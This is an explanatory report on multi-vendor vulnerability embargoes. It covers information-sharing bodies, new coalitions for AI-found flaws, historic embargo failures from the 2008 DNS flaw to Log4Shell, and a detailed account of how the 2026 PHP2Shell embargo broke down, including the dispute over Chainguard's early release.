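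Most ISAC members run software that other people wrote, so an ISAC is a good way to spread a warning when a fix comes out or to describe an attack in progress, but a poor place to share details of a flaw nobody has patched. If Libsatchel's flaw affected hospital equipment, a health-sector ISAC could tell hospitals on day 40 which products to update first. On day 26, many of them would have nothing to install. Centres such as the IT-ISAC are an exception because their members are technology companies, some of which can fix the affected code themselves.

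AI has led to new information-sharing centres and plans for more. In May 2026, eight large US communications companies, including AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, set up the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC, or C2 ISAC (McCann, 2026, *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative*). In September, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the Multi-State ISAC to help state and local governments use AI in their defences.

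The Trump administration also proposed a separate ISAC for AI in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said talks were continuing and gave no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres instead. The IT-ISAC has an interest in that outcome, but a new centre would need time to earn its members' trust.

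### Governments: JCDC and Gold Eagle

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's main programme for working with private companies. Participation is voluntary and, according to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*, does not affect a company's chances of winning federal contracts. Companies, government agencies and foreign governments use it to plan for threats and respond to incidents. It is therefore better suited to organising a response once attackers are using a flaw, or once a fix needs to reach many operators, than to developing the fix.

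The JCDC has lost much of the staff who did this work. Its support staff from the technology company ICF fell from more than 100 people to ten when a contract expired in July 2025, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. A year later, in August 2026, Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security company Corridor, urged the government to restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). In November, CISA had no place on the White House's new AI task force, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026).

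The government's newer programme, Gold Eagle, deals directly with AI-found flaws. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created this clearinghouse, which opened in July and has a broader scope than the CISA tool of the same name. The Treasury Department hosts it, and CISA and the Department of War help run it. AI developers and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle is meant to reduce duplicate scanning, check and rank reports, and get fixes to the people who need them faster.

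When Gold Eagle opened, reports entered through VINCE, which CISA has since replaced with VINCE-NT for its own cases. Gold Eagle serves both the people who fix code and the people who defend networks, so its staff have to decide which details each group receives, and when. Vendors need the technical details before a patch exists, while network defenders mostly need to know which patch to install first, or how to reduce the risk if they cannot install it.

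Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who runs the company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacks the analysts for a programme of this size. She also warned that a single store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target for adversaries". That risk grows with each report, because the store becomes more valuable to steal. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, expects finders to keep reporting flaws to maintainers first and to use the clearinghouse only for those that need national coordination. If Lorenc is right, the store will be smaller than its critics fear, but it will hold some of the most dangerous flaws.

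Companies also want legal protection before they share. A 2015 US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, shields them from some liability when they exchange threat information and defensive measures. When the law firm Wiley Rein published *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* in September 2026, the law was due to expire on September 30. The firm advised companies to ask their lawyers whether the law covers Gold Eagle, and suggested that contracts could fill any gap. The same contracts could set a penalty for leaks.

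### Industry groups for AI-found flaws

Companies set up their own groups in 2026, mostly to fix open-source code. In June the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, launched Akrites with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Red Hat and others, including banks and telecoms companies. The founding members contribute engineers and money to a shared response team, which follows one confidential disclosure process. Akrites sends its fixes back to the original projects and takes over a critical package only if it has no active maintainer. It planned to start accepting reports of AI-found flaws in September (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*).

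Akrites can help earlier than linux-distros, which expects a fix to be nearly ready. If Libsatchel's maintainers had been unreachable, linux-distros would have had no fix to package, but a shared response team could have written one. The drawback is that Akrites has a wider membership. Some of the companies that pay for Akrites use the code, so the team needs a clear rule on whether a member's engineers may warn their own employer, which linux-distros does not allow.

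Chainguard leads Athena, a similar coalition of about two dozen companies. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Athena removes duplicates and sends reports to maintainers in batches. Many of its members have access to bug-finding models through programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

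Athena also plans to build hardened versions of affected projects before the flaws become public. Giving those versions to customers before the disclosure date would be risky, and linux-distros forbids its members from doing so.

IBM and Red Hat have a third project, Lightwell. Some companies belong to more than one of these groups, and Red Hat is also on linux-distros, so the same flaw can reach one company by several routes with different rules. Lorenc hopes the groups will cooperate, with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Until they agree on one, a finder who reports to two groups at once may create two embargoes with different end dates, and the public will learn of the flaw on the earlier date.

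## Why did earlier multi-vendor embargoes fail?

Embargoes on widely shared technology were failing long before AI models began to find flaws. Five cases from 2008 to 2021 cover most of the ways they fail. The secret usually held for much of the agreed period, and the people harmed were those who got no warning or too little time to install a fix.

### The DNS flaw, 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. Early in 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a fast way to plant false answers in the DNS servers that internet providers and companies run for their users. A server stores the answers it receives, so one false entry could send everyone who used that server to an attacker's copy of a bank or mail site. Engineers call this cache poisoning. The weakness was in the protocol's design and affected dozens of vendors'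 products.

At the end of March a small group of DNS engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters and agreed to release patches together on July 8. Nobody leaked the plan, and Microsoft, Cisco and the makers of BIND, a widely used DNS server, all released their patches on schedule. A DNS server accepts an answer only if the answer carries the right identifying number, one of 65,536, and the patch added another unpredictable number that an attacker would have to match. Because this makes every kind of guessing harder, someone reading the patch could tell that guessing was the danger but not what shortcut Kaminsky had found.

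Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate publicly until his talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August. That would have given administrators about a month to install the patch, but they got only 13 days. On July 21 Thomas Dullien, a German researcher who had not agreed to stay quiet, published a guess at the method. Matasano, a security company that Kaminsky had briefed in confidence, then posted an explanation that confirmed it. The company quickly took the post down and apologised, but readers had already copied it. Attack code was public within days, and before the end of the month attackers had poisoned a server that AT&T ran in Texas.

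Matasano could have avoided publishing its post, but Dullien's guess was unavoidable because Kaminsky had told every expert in the field that a flaw existed and roughly where to look.

### Heartbleed, 2014

OpenSSL released its fix for Heartbleed two days earlier than planned because a second team had found the flaw. Heartbleed let anybody who could connect to a vulnerable server read pieces of its memory, including passwords and encryption keys, and it had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years. Neel Mehta of Google's security team found it in March 2014. Google told the OpenSSL project on April 1, and the project planned to publish on April 9. At the start of April, engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the same flaw and told Finland's national cyber security centre, which contacted OpenSSL on April 7. OpenSSL's developers thought a second finder made a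 leak more likely, so they released the fix that day.

By then Google had patched its own services, and CloudFlare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for many other sites, had also learned of the flaw early. Amazon's cloud business and Yahoo had heard nothing. The Linux distributions' private list received a short notice without technical details only hours before publication. Within a day researchers showed they could read Yahoo users' passwords. The Canada Revenue Agency reported that someone had used the flaw to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers before the agency closed its website.

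OpenSSL could not have stopped Codenomicon from finding the flaw, and publishing at once was a reasonable response. Notifying some parties earlier than others is harder to defend, because the choice seems to have depended on private contacts rather than any published rule about who needed to know.

### KRACK, 2017

Mathy Vanhoef discovered KRACK, the attack on Wi-Fi encryption whose vendor list grew from six to 84. On July 15, 2017, he told OpenBSD, a volunteer-run, security-focused operating system, about it and expected to publish around the end of August. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, objected that holding back a finished fix for a month discourages volunteers. As a compromise, Vanhoef let the project release its fix without saying what it was for.

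CERT/CC then joined the case and sent a wide notice to vendors on August 28, and the publication date moved to October 16. OpenBSD released its fix on August 30. For the next 47 days, while most other vendors were still preparing, anyone could have worked out the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Nobody is known to have done so, and the embargo ended on schedule. Vanhoef later called the compromise a bad decision and said that OpenBSD would be told of future flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

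OpenBSD had the finder's permission, so it did not break its word. The problem was that it had a separate arrangement when the date moved for everyone else. The Vultron rules now prevent this by setting a single embargo for the whole case. Vanhoef's remedy, notifying the project later, is also what CERT/CC suggests for a vendor whose policy does not fit the embargo. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), given to the US Senate by CERT/CC's technical manager for vulnerability analysis, calls this a "difficult choice". It protects the other vendors' customers at the expense of that vendor's own, who may get a hurried fix. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Tyzenhaus, 2018), a set of CERT/CC slides, uses KRACK as an example of the problems of coordinating many vendors, including conflicting disclosure policies.

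### Meltdown and Spectre: who knew, and when

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them before the prediction is confirmed. This technique, speculative execution, leaves traces in the processor's fast memory. Meltdown and Spectre use those traces to infer data that belongs to another program or to the operating system. Cloud customers who shared a machine were at particular risk. Updates to operating systems and to microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, could reduce the danger, but Manion told the senators that fully removing most of the flaws would require newly designed hardware.

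Google Project Zero reported the flaws to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017. Its usual 90-day deadline would have been August 30. Intel (2018) told the House Energy and Commerce Committee in a letter that Project Zero extended the date to January 9, 2018, after consulting the companies working on repairs. This set the embargo at 222 days, almost five times CERT/CC's default. Intel's customers received information only after agreeing to keep it confidential until January 9, which was a more formal promise than the embargoes CERT/CC describes.

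It is unclear who was in charge of the Meltdown and Spectre embargo. The seven companies that answered the House committee generally said that Project Zero had set it, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018). But Matt Linton, of Google's incident response team, said on a Black Hat panel in August 2018 that the chipmakers "owned the embargo" and decided whom to tell, according to SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018). If both accounts are right, one party controlled the date, others controlled the membership, and nobody was responsible for checking that the two were compatible.

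The June disclosure included fewer than ten companies, according to the House committee's count, quoted in Defense Daily. Within ten days, Arm told partners that design their own chips on its architecture, because only they could examine those designs. Arm waited until January 2018 to tell partners that manufacture its finished designs, because it would supply their fix. Joyce Kim, Arm's chief marketing officer, defended this order in *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (2018).

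Google's Project Zero does not give the rest of the company early word of the flaws it finds. Its email to the chipmakers said that it had told nobody else, including Google, and that informing others was now up to them. The chipmakers missed that passage and assumed that Google knew. According to SearchSecurity's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018), Linton's team therefore learned of the flaws in mid-July, 45 days after the report. The delay left Google less time to protect one of the largest clouds in the world.

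For about five months, the companies handling Meltdown and Spectre mostly worked apart. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat told the Black Hat audience that chipmakers seldom talk to one another and do not like to share information. Browser makers joined only in late October, after Microsoft had built a proof of concept that worked in a web browser. Before competitors could meet, their lawyers had to write an agreement to protect proprietary information, according to SC Magazine's *Google, Microsoft and Red Hat dish on the Meltdown/Spectre backstory* (2018). At the meeting in early November, a Google engineer explained Retpoline, Google's defence against one form of Spectre, to Microsoft and others. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called the meeting the turning point. Microsoft later told Congress, in a letter that Tyzenhaus quotes, that a case this complicated can require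 a "shared-bus" model, which CERT/CC later built into VINCE.

The maintainers of Linux for Intel-type processors learned around the end of October. Red Hat, whose engineers had to prepare fixes for its corporate customers, learned at the end of November, less than six weeks before the planned release. In *Handling of embargoed security issues*, Lutomirski (2018) wrote that the upstream Linux developers outside Intel who had timely notice could be counted "on a very small number of fingers on one hand". Those few were writing the fix but had no way to communicate with the distributions that would have to package it.

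### How public code gave the secret away

Linux developers work in public and could not hide a change of this size. By mid-2017, researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria had developed KAISER, a patch that separates the kernel's memory from the memory of ordinary programs. The researchers wrote it to stop a lesser attack and did not know that it would also help against Meltdown, according to the Taipei Times (2018). The Linux developers could adapt KAISER in the open and give the lesser attack as their reason.

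People who followed Linux closely did not believe the stated reason for the change. It slowed computers down, yet Linus Torvalds, who leads the project and usually blocks such patches, let it through. Willison (2018), in *14th January 2018*, quotes one observer who thought it looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". Someone had also removed the explanatory comments from the code, and testers of Windows had been receiving a similar change since November. Over Christmas, an AMD engineer explained on the public Linux mailing list that AMD's processors did not need the patch. The message mentioned speculative memory references, which revealed almost all of the secret.

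On January 1 an anonymous blogger described an embargoed processor flaw and suggested that it affected the big cloud providers. The next day The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) pieced together details of the flaw from the patches, the AMD message and a blog post from the previous July. In that post, the researcher Anders Fogh had described a failed attempt at a very similar attack. The companies then moved publication forward from January 9 to January 3.

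Other researchers made the same discovery independently. Adafruit's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018), which reposts an extract from The Verge, reports that the Graz team finished a working attack on December 3 and emailed Intel at once. Nine days later, Intel replied that it already knew and told them when they could go public. This rediscovery did not end the embargo, because the Graz researchers reported the attack and then waited. A less scrupulous team could have sold it. Three weeks after the disclosure, panellists at a Linux conference in Sydney mentioned rumours that someone had sold it, but offered no evidence.

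*The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018), written for the Linux news site LWN, reports on a discussion of the Meltdown and Spectre embargo. Kees Cook, who works on kernel security at Google, argued that the embargo had been fairly successful and that the real problem was who got notice. The embargo lasted six months and broke six days early. Cook said that if it had broken in July, fixes would not have been available for months. His point is strong, and Doerr's surprise that thousands of people had kept the secret for so long supports it.

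Secrecy made some of the fixes worse, however. The developers could not prepare the Spectre patches in public, because even the words "speculative execution" would have revealed the problem. When the embargo ended, those patches were in poor shape and some did not work as intended, according to Jonathan Corbet, LWN's executive editor, who chaired the panel. The Meltdown patch was better prepared and had public review, but it was also the main clue to the secret.

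### Who had no notice

The FreeBSD operating system project was told at Christmas, about 11 days before the embargo broke. FreeBSD shares no code with the Linux kernel's memory management and needed its own fix. Benno Rice, a FreeBSD developer, thought the hardware vendors had been too worried about a leak to tell everyone, and did not suspect malice. He noted that volunteer projects often lack the commercial relationships through which early warnings are shared. De Raadt, whose OpenBSD had shipped the KRACK fix early, called Google's conduct "selective disclosure", according to Digital Journal.

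The largest cloud companies had at least 60 days to prepare, Digital Journal reported, while their smaller competitors learned of Meltdown and Spectre from the news. The cloud providers DigitalOcean, Linode, OVH, Packet, Scaleway and Vultr set up a shared Slack channel to exchange information. Amazon and members of the Red Hat and Ubuntu teams joined later, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*. In *Update on Spectre and Meltdown mitigations*, Exoscale, a smaller provider that also joined, blamed Intel's poor communication and admitted that only one of its sites was yet protected against all the published flaws. Divio, a web hosting company, made its customers' sites read-only while it waited for fixes to its operating system.

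The smaller providers bought their processors from Intel, just as Amazon did. Corbet worried that routinely giving early notice to only the largest cloud providers would give them a commercial advantage, since security-conscious customers would have reason to choose them. Jessie Frazelle, a Microsoft engineer on the same panel, objected that nobody could tell what separated insiders from outsiders. A small provider could not apply to join because there were no published criteria.

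### What the companies told Congress

On January 24, 2018, the House committee announced letters to Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Tung's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* reports that the committee's leaders asked whether the secrecy had been appropriate when so many firms were "caught off guard". None of the seven had told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government's own response team, about the flaws before January 3. The Senate Commerce Committee asked 12 companies and found that only IBM had contacted the US government beforehand, according to MeriTalk (2018).

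Intel told the House committee that it had planned to brief governments before January 9, but that the leak came first. It also argued that an earlier warning would have done little good. The attacks depend on running a program on the target machine, and most industrial control systems, which run equipment such as power plants, do not let outsiders load and run programs. Intel reasoned that telling the operators would not have sped up repairs and would have raised the risk of a leak. Linton likewise said the government was left out because it could have done nothing with the knowledge.

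Manion politely disagreed, testifying that the companies had followed current practice but "arguably tuned too far" towards preventing a leak. People who protect critical infrastructure need accurate advice on the day of disclosure, even if they cannot write a patch. Without it, many organisations dropped more urgent work to understand a problem that posed little danger to some of them. Manion thought that individual users might gain little security from the updates, and that operators of safety-critical equipment should not install them without thorough testing. A prepared coordinator could have published that advice on January 3.

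Several of the first updates caused new problems. Intel's microcode made computers unstable. Some AMD machines would not start after a Windows update. Microsoft's first Meltdown update for Windows 7 and Server 2008 let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer. Manion blames the technical complexity of the flaws as well as the lack of time, so the embargo was not the only cause. The leak shortened the embargo by only six days, and some of the faulty updates came from companies that had known about the flaws for months. Earlier contact between competitors would probably have helped more than keeping to the planned disclosure date of January 9.

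The senators were angriest about foreign companies. John Thune, who chaired the hearing on July 11, said that Chinese manufacturers including Huawei had known before the US government did. Linton said that Lenovo, also Chinese, was informed, but that the claim that its engineers had told Beijing was speculation. A man in the Black Hat audience then identified himself as one of the Lenovo employees involved, and said that only about a dozen people there had known, all in the United States. Nobody produced evidence of a leak to the Chinese government.

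Vendors told Manion's team that telling governments first is difficult because governments are both customers and regulators, and it is hard to decide which ones to tell. Microsoft already ran a programme that gave qualified governments five days' notice, but Manion pointed out that this embargo broke six days early, so even those governments would have found out from the news.

Congress did not legislate. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) quotes Thune's hope that industry would manage "without Congress mandating a solution". On July 17 Thune and Representative Greg Walden wrote to CERT/CC that it was unclear whether companies had had enough time to test and install patches, according to Federal Times' *Tech vulnerability disclosure process is flawed, lawmakers warn* (2018). Practice had begun to change by then. When researchers found a fourth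 variant in 2018, Arm told the US government before publication and gave affected manufacturers about a month's notice, including the kind of partner it had not told until January in the first disclosure.

### Log4Shell, 2021

Log4j is a small library that Java programs use to record what they do. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it, and thousands of products contain it, often without their owners' knowledge. On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun, who worked on the security team at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, reported that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to record specially written text. China's authorities later penalised Alibaba Cloud over its handling of the report.

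The maintainers wrote the fix in their public repository, as they would for an ordinary bug, and the change was visible by November 30. The network company Cloudflare later found traces of an attack attempted on December 1. On December 8 Alibaba's team warned Apache that people in Chinese security chat groups were discussing the details. Attack code was public the next day, and the maintainers rushed out a release by December 10. That release did not fully fix the flaw, so they had to publish two more versions within about a week.

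No vendor outside the Log4j project had a patched product ready. Administrators spent the rest of December searching their systems for copies of the library, and Belgium's defence ministry had to cut off part of its network after an attack. In one sense this was not a multi-vendor embargo, since only the finder and the maintainers had agreed to keep quiet. Telling more vendors in advance would have helped the biggest ones, but no list could have included everyone who had copied the library.

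Attackers may have read the public fix. The dates fit, but nobody has proved it, and another researcher may have found the flaw independently. Either way, by working in public, the maintainers lost their one advantage, which was that few people knew where to look. In the PHP case of 2026, attacks also started days before the patches.

### What a better process could have prevented

Leaving out affected parties was the most fixable failure. Manion's testimony sets out a notification order that follows the supply chain, starting with the makers of the original component, then the vendors that build on it, and, in rare cases, major service providers and the bodies that protect critical infrastructure. CERT/CC notifies more parties than the chipmakers did, so it wants shorter embargoes when a flaw affects more of them. Under this approach, FreeBSD, the Linux distributions and the smaller cloud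 providers would have learned of Meltdown and Spectre some weeks before a disclosure date earlier than January 9. Fixes this difficult might not have been ready by then, but the companies barely talked to one another for five of the seven months, and some of that time could have been saved.

A standing arrangement for the next case also helps. Cook told the Sydney panel that the Linux community's existing disclosure process was meant for software flaws, not hardware ones, while Rice thought hardware flaws should follow much the same process. The Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* now describes a separate hardware security team, which handles only embargoed hardware flaws because these usually affect every operating system and require many vendors to coordinate. Manion doubted that one global coordinator could handle nearly every such case. CERT/CC already shares some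 information with coordinators in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands, and the testimony suggests a more formal network of coordinators as one possible answer. It also mentions an agreement among national response teams, and non-governmental organisations or businesses independent enough of any one government.

No process can stop an outsider from guessing an embargoed flaw or finding it independently. A usable fix finished well before the planned date can reduce the harm, because the group can then publish within hours. OpenSSL could do that in 2014. Red Hat had to rush in 2018, and the Log4j maintainers had no finished fix to release.

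| Cause | Where it happened | Could a better process have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public code change | Log4Shell; Meltdown | Log4Shell: largely, by writing the fix in private. Meltdown: only in part, because so large a change needed public review |
| Rumour and speculation | DNS, when Dullien guessed the method; Meltdown and Spectre, when bloggers and reporters joined the clues | No, but a shorter gap between the first public clue and full publication would have left less time to guess |
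| A member acting early | KRACK, with the finder's permission; DNS, when Matasano confirmed the guess | Yes, with one date for everybody and fewer confidential briefings |
| Simultaneous discovery | Heartbleed; Meltdown, when the Graz team found it too | No, but a fix kept ready for early release limits the harm |
| Exclusion | Heartbleed; Meltdown and Spectre | Mostly, with published criteria for early notice, at the price of more recipients and a shorter embargo |

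## What went wrong in the 2026 PHP embargo?

The embargo on two critical PHP flaws held for ten weeks in 2026, then broke down over its last two days. An outsider posted the flaws' CVE IDs on a forum, one of the finders published a video by mistake, and a member of the embargo group released the fix early. All of that could have happened in 2008, but this time researchers had found the flaws with AI models, and anyone who heard a rumour could use a similar model to search the same code.

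Security companies use the name PHP2Shell for two PHP flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. Under the right conditions, either flaw lets an attacker without an account run commands on a server that uses PHP. One is in PHP's memory management and the other is in its error handling. Nearly every request to a PHP website passes through that code, so the flaws were serious and hard to fix without breaking something else.

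### The fix that stalled in 2024

In 2024, the security company Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside security audit in years, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a post by the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that pays some of PHP's core developers. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab found, a developer on contract to the Foundation noticed the first signs of what became CVE-2026-109618. The developers could imagine an attack, but nobody found a way to carry one out, and other problems had clearer consequences.

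The PHP security team wrote several competing fixes, but each would have caused problems for someone. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), one broke compatibility with older code, another added a new way to crash servers, and another forced changes to thousands of third-party extensions. The team was small and made decisions by consensus. Its members feared shipping the wrong fix, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making process and lack of resources.

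None of this was an embargo. There was no agreed date, and apparently no outsider was waiting to publish, because the finder was one of PHP's own developers. The team therefore did not face the pressure that Project Zero's deadlines put on a vendor. It had to weigh certain damage to working websites against an attack that nobody had managed to build. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action in 2024. That is a little unfair to people who kept trying, but the team still had no fix when AI models made the attack practical.

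### Ten weeks of preparation

The security company Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. On August 11, Calif researcher Ryan A reported that the memory flaw let attackers run commands on a server. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. Wiz followed on August 24, and OpenAI reported more ways to reach the flaw on September 18. Calif had used the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, and Wiz had found both flaws independently. Calif credited another researcher with the original discovery and the first exploit, according to Greig.

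The Foundation also calls OpenAI's report independent. But Calif was working under a programme that OpenAI ran, so their same-day reports are weaker evidence of independent rediscovery than the report from Wiz, a separate company, 13 days later. Either way, by late August at least three companies knew how to attack the software behind about 70% of websites, and PHP had not released a fix.

From August 11 the repair was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. Several people worked on it full time, and towards the end around the clock and through weekends. The planned release date, October 22, was 72 days after the first report, well over CERT/CC's 45-day default but within the customary 90 days.

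Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, said close to 100 vendors were working to that date (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). OpenAI says it led the coalition, while PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections in advance. A company like Cloudflare can block known attacks on the sites it serves before their owners have updated anything.

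Some members learned the details very late. The distributions on the linux-distros list had them for only two days instead of the planned three. Chainguard, the security company behind the Athena coalition, got them on October 17. Late notice leaves less time for a leak, but it also meant that distributors were still building their packages when the details got out.

### The last ten days

The table gives the sequence of events in UTC. The time PHP reserved the CVE IDs comes from *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a tracking page by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning. The October 16 entry relies on an account from Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive.

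| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 12, 21:03 | PHP's numbering authority reserves the two CVE IDs |
| October 16 | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP; Chainguard finds the flaw that night |
| October 17 | Chainguard receives the full details; Amazon's decoy servers log an attack attempt |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The CVE IDs begin to circulate online, and PHP moves the release from October 22 to October 21 |
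| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its proof of concept, then deletes it |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes images that contain the fix |
| October 21, about 14:00 | PHP releases the fixed versions |

According to Lorenc, the hint to Chainguard contained no technical details. He says Chainguard then ran its own tools and a frontier AI model on PHP, with a basic prompt asking for bad vulnerabilities, and found the flaw the same night. Lorenc was defending a decision when he said this, so he had a reason to make the search sound easy. Still, anyone who hears that "something is coming in PHP" learns which program to search and that there is something to find.

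Attack traffic recorded by Amazon is the strongest evidence in the case that attackers knew of the flaws before October 20. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) describes traffic reaching Amazon's honeypots (decoy servers that attract attackers) from an address on a commercial anonymisation network. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, wrote that it was unclear how the attacker had obtained the information. More attempts came in the hours before the release, and they differed enough that Amazon suspects more than one attacker. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Nobody has established which, or whether the attempts would have worked on a real server.

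The public leak was an accident. A user of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, posted the two CVE IDs to warn others who follow PHP's four-week release cycle that the coming release was urgent. The user had not known of any embargo, and said a contact had told them there was none. They later apologised and took full responsibility, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Other people were leaking at the same time, so the embargo would probably have suffered even without this post.

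The information that circulated on October 20 included an incorrect release time and a severity score of 10.0, the maximum, when the real score was 9.2. It did not include technical details. Someone who finds a reserved CVE ID has no good way to learn that the flaw is under embargo, because the public record has no description yet. The PHP Foundation had run into a similar gap in GitHub's private advisories, the pages where maintainers and reporters discuss a flaw. In August, its *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warned that an advisory "has no field for an embargo or a disclosure date".

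The Foundation decided against releasing the fix at once because distributors were still packaging it and most people would have had no easy way to update. Instead, it brought its announcement forward and moved the release up by one day. That gave distributors about 23 hours from the first posts, compared with the few hours they had with Heartbleed, but it left the rumour public overnight.

About five hours after the first posts, Calif published a video of its proof of concept working against several targets. Copies kept spreading after Calif deleted the original. The Foundation said this "accelerated development" of other people's exploits. Its staff examined several of these that evening and found none that worked. CERT/CC's rules would not have forced the embargo to end, because a video is not working exploit code, and the group kept the embargo in place for another 18 hours.

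### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard distributes software as container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Like other distributors, it had received the PHP patch early so that its users could update at the moment of disclosure. On October 21 it published its fixed images more than six hours before everyone else. The Foundation complained publicly the same day, and Chainguard did not answer The Record's request for comment. Lorenc explained himself on LinkedIn on October 22, and Adermann, who said he had written the Foundation's statement, replied to the post.

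Lorenc began by praising the PHP team and apologising for the extra stress. He wrote that Chainguard released early because it had needed little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit, much was already public about the coming fixes, and there was evidence that attackers were already exploiting the flaw. He said that by the night of Tuesday, October 20, other security companies in the group had confirmed that attackers were using the flaws. He held a video call with several other researchers, decided to ship, and says he notified the group immediately. He added that disclosure guidelines allow an early release once there is evidence of exploitation, and that Chainguard had made the images available to everybody, not only to its customers.

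Adermann called the statement about exploits false. "There were no confirmed exploits," he wrote, and vendors had reported only probing and attempted exploits in the group's Slack channel. No successful attack had been reported when PHP released the fix. He said the group had reviewed the embargo repeatedly as new information came in, and that Chainguard had acted "unilaterally without any communication with the PHP team." That contradicts Lorenc's account of the notice. As Barnes points out, neither man says exactly who was told or when, so both could be describing the night honestly if Lorenc's message reached other members but not the PHP team.

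The disagreement about exploitation is partly about what the word means. CERT/CC's test for ending an embargo is evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw or have code that can, and failed attempts do not clearly meet it. Barnes, who sides with the Foundation, argues that if probing were enough there would be no embargoes, because someone is always probing. This goes too far, because although routine scanning is constant, an attempt aimed at an unpublished flaw means that an outsider has learned something. Amazon's honeypots had recorded such an attempt on October 17. By the night of October 20, however, the CVE IDs and the video were public, so a new burst of attempts was much weaker evidence of that. Amazon published its finding only after the release, and it isn't clear whether anyone in the Slack channel knew of it that night.

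Lorenc's argument from rediscovery is the stronger one. Everybody following the story on Tuesday had at least as good a hint as Chainguard got on Friday. If one company could turn that hint into an exploit without much effort, attackers with similar models might do it before Wednesday afternoon. But Whittaker thinks the flaws were difficult to exploit, which held most attackers back. A specialist company with a frontier model may have had an easier time than most attackers did.

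The early release is harder to defend for its effect on everyone else. Making the images public answers the charge of favouring customers, but most people who run PHP get it from a Linux distribution or a web host and could not switch suppliers overnight. For them, the release only exposed the fix to attackers. The Foundation wrote that any attacker could now study it "in binary form" while other users were still waiting, but it did not point to an attack that came from the images. GreyNoise recorded its first related scan 55 minutes after the images appeared, but by then the CVE IDs had been circulating for more than 17 hours and Amazon had seen earlier attempts, so the timing is weak evidence that the images prompted the scan.

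Barnes objects that breaking the embargo gained only six hours. But six hours is also a short time for attackers, which limits the damage. The remaining problem is how Chainguard made the decision. CERT/CC lets any participant leave an embargo, and Lorenc may even have been right about the danger. If so, the useful step was to press the PHP team to release for everyone at once. If Adermann is right that the team heard nothing from Chainguard, it never had the chance to consider that. The Openwall list forbids its members to ship an unexplained fix early for much the same reason, since one member's judgement would end the protection of all the others.

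### Release day

PHP released versions 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35 at about 14:00 UTC on October 21. Many websites had already gone offline as a precaution, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). Operators had received a warning to take their sites down if they did not have time to patch. These shutdowns, rather than attacks, were the most visible disruption of the day. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline that day, while *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) counts dozens and describes the interruptions as brief.

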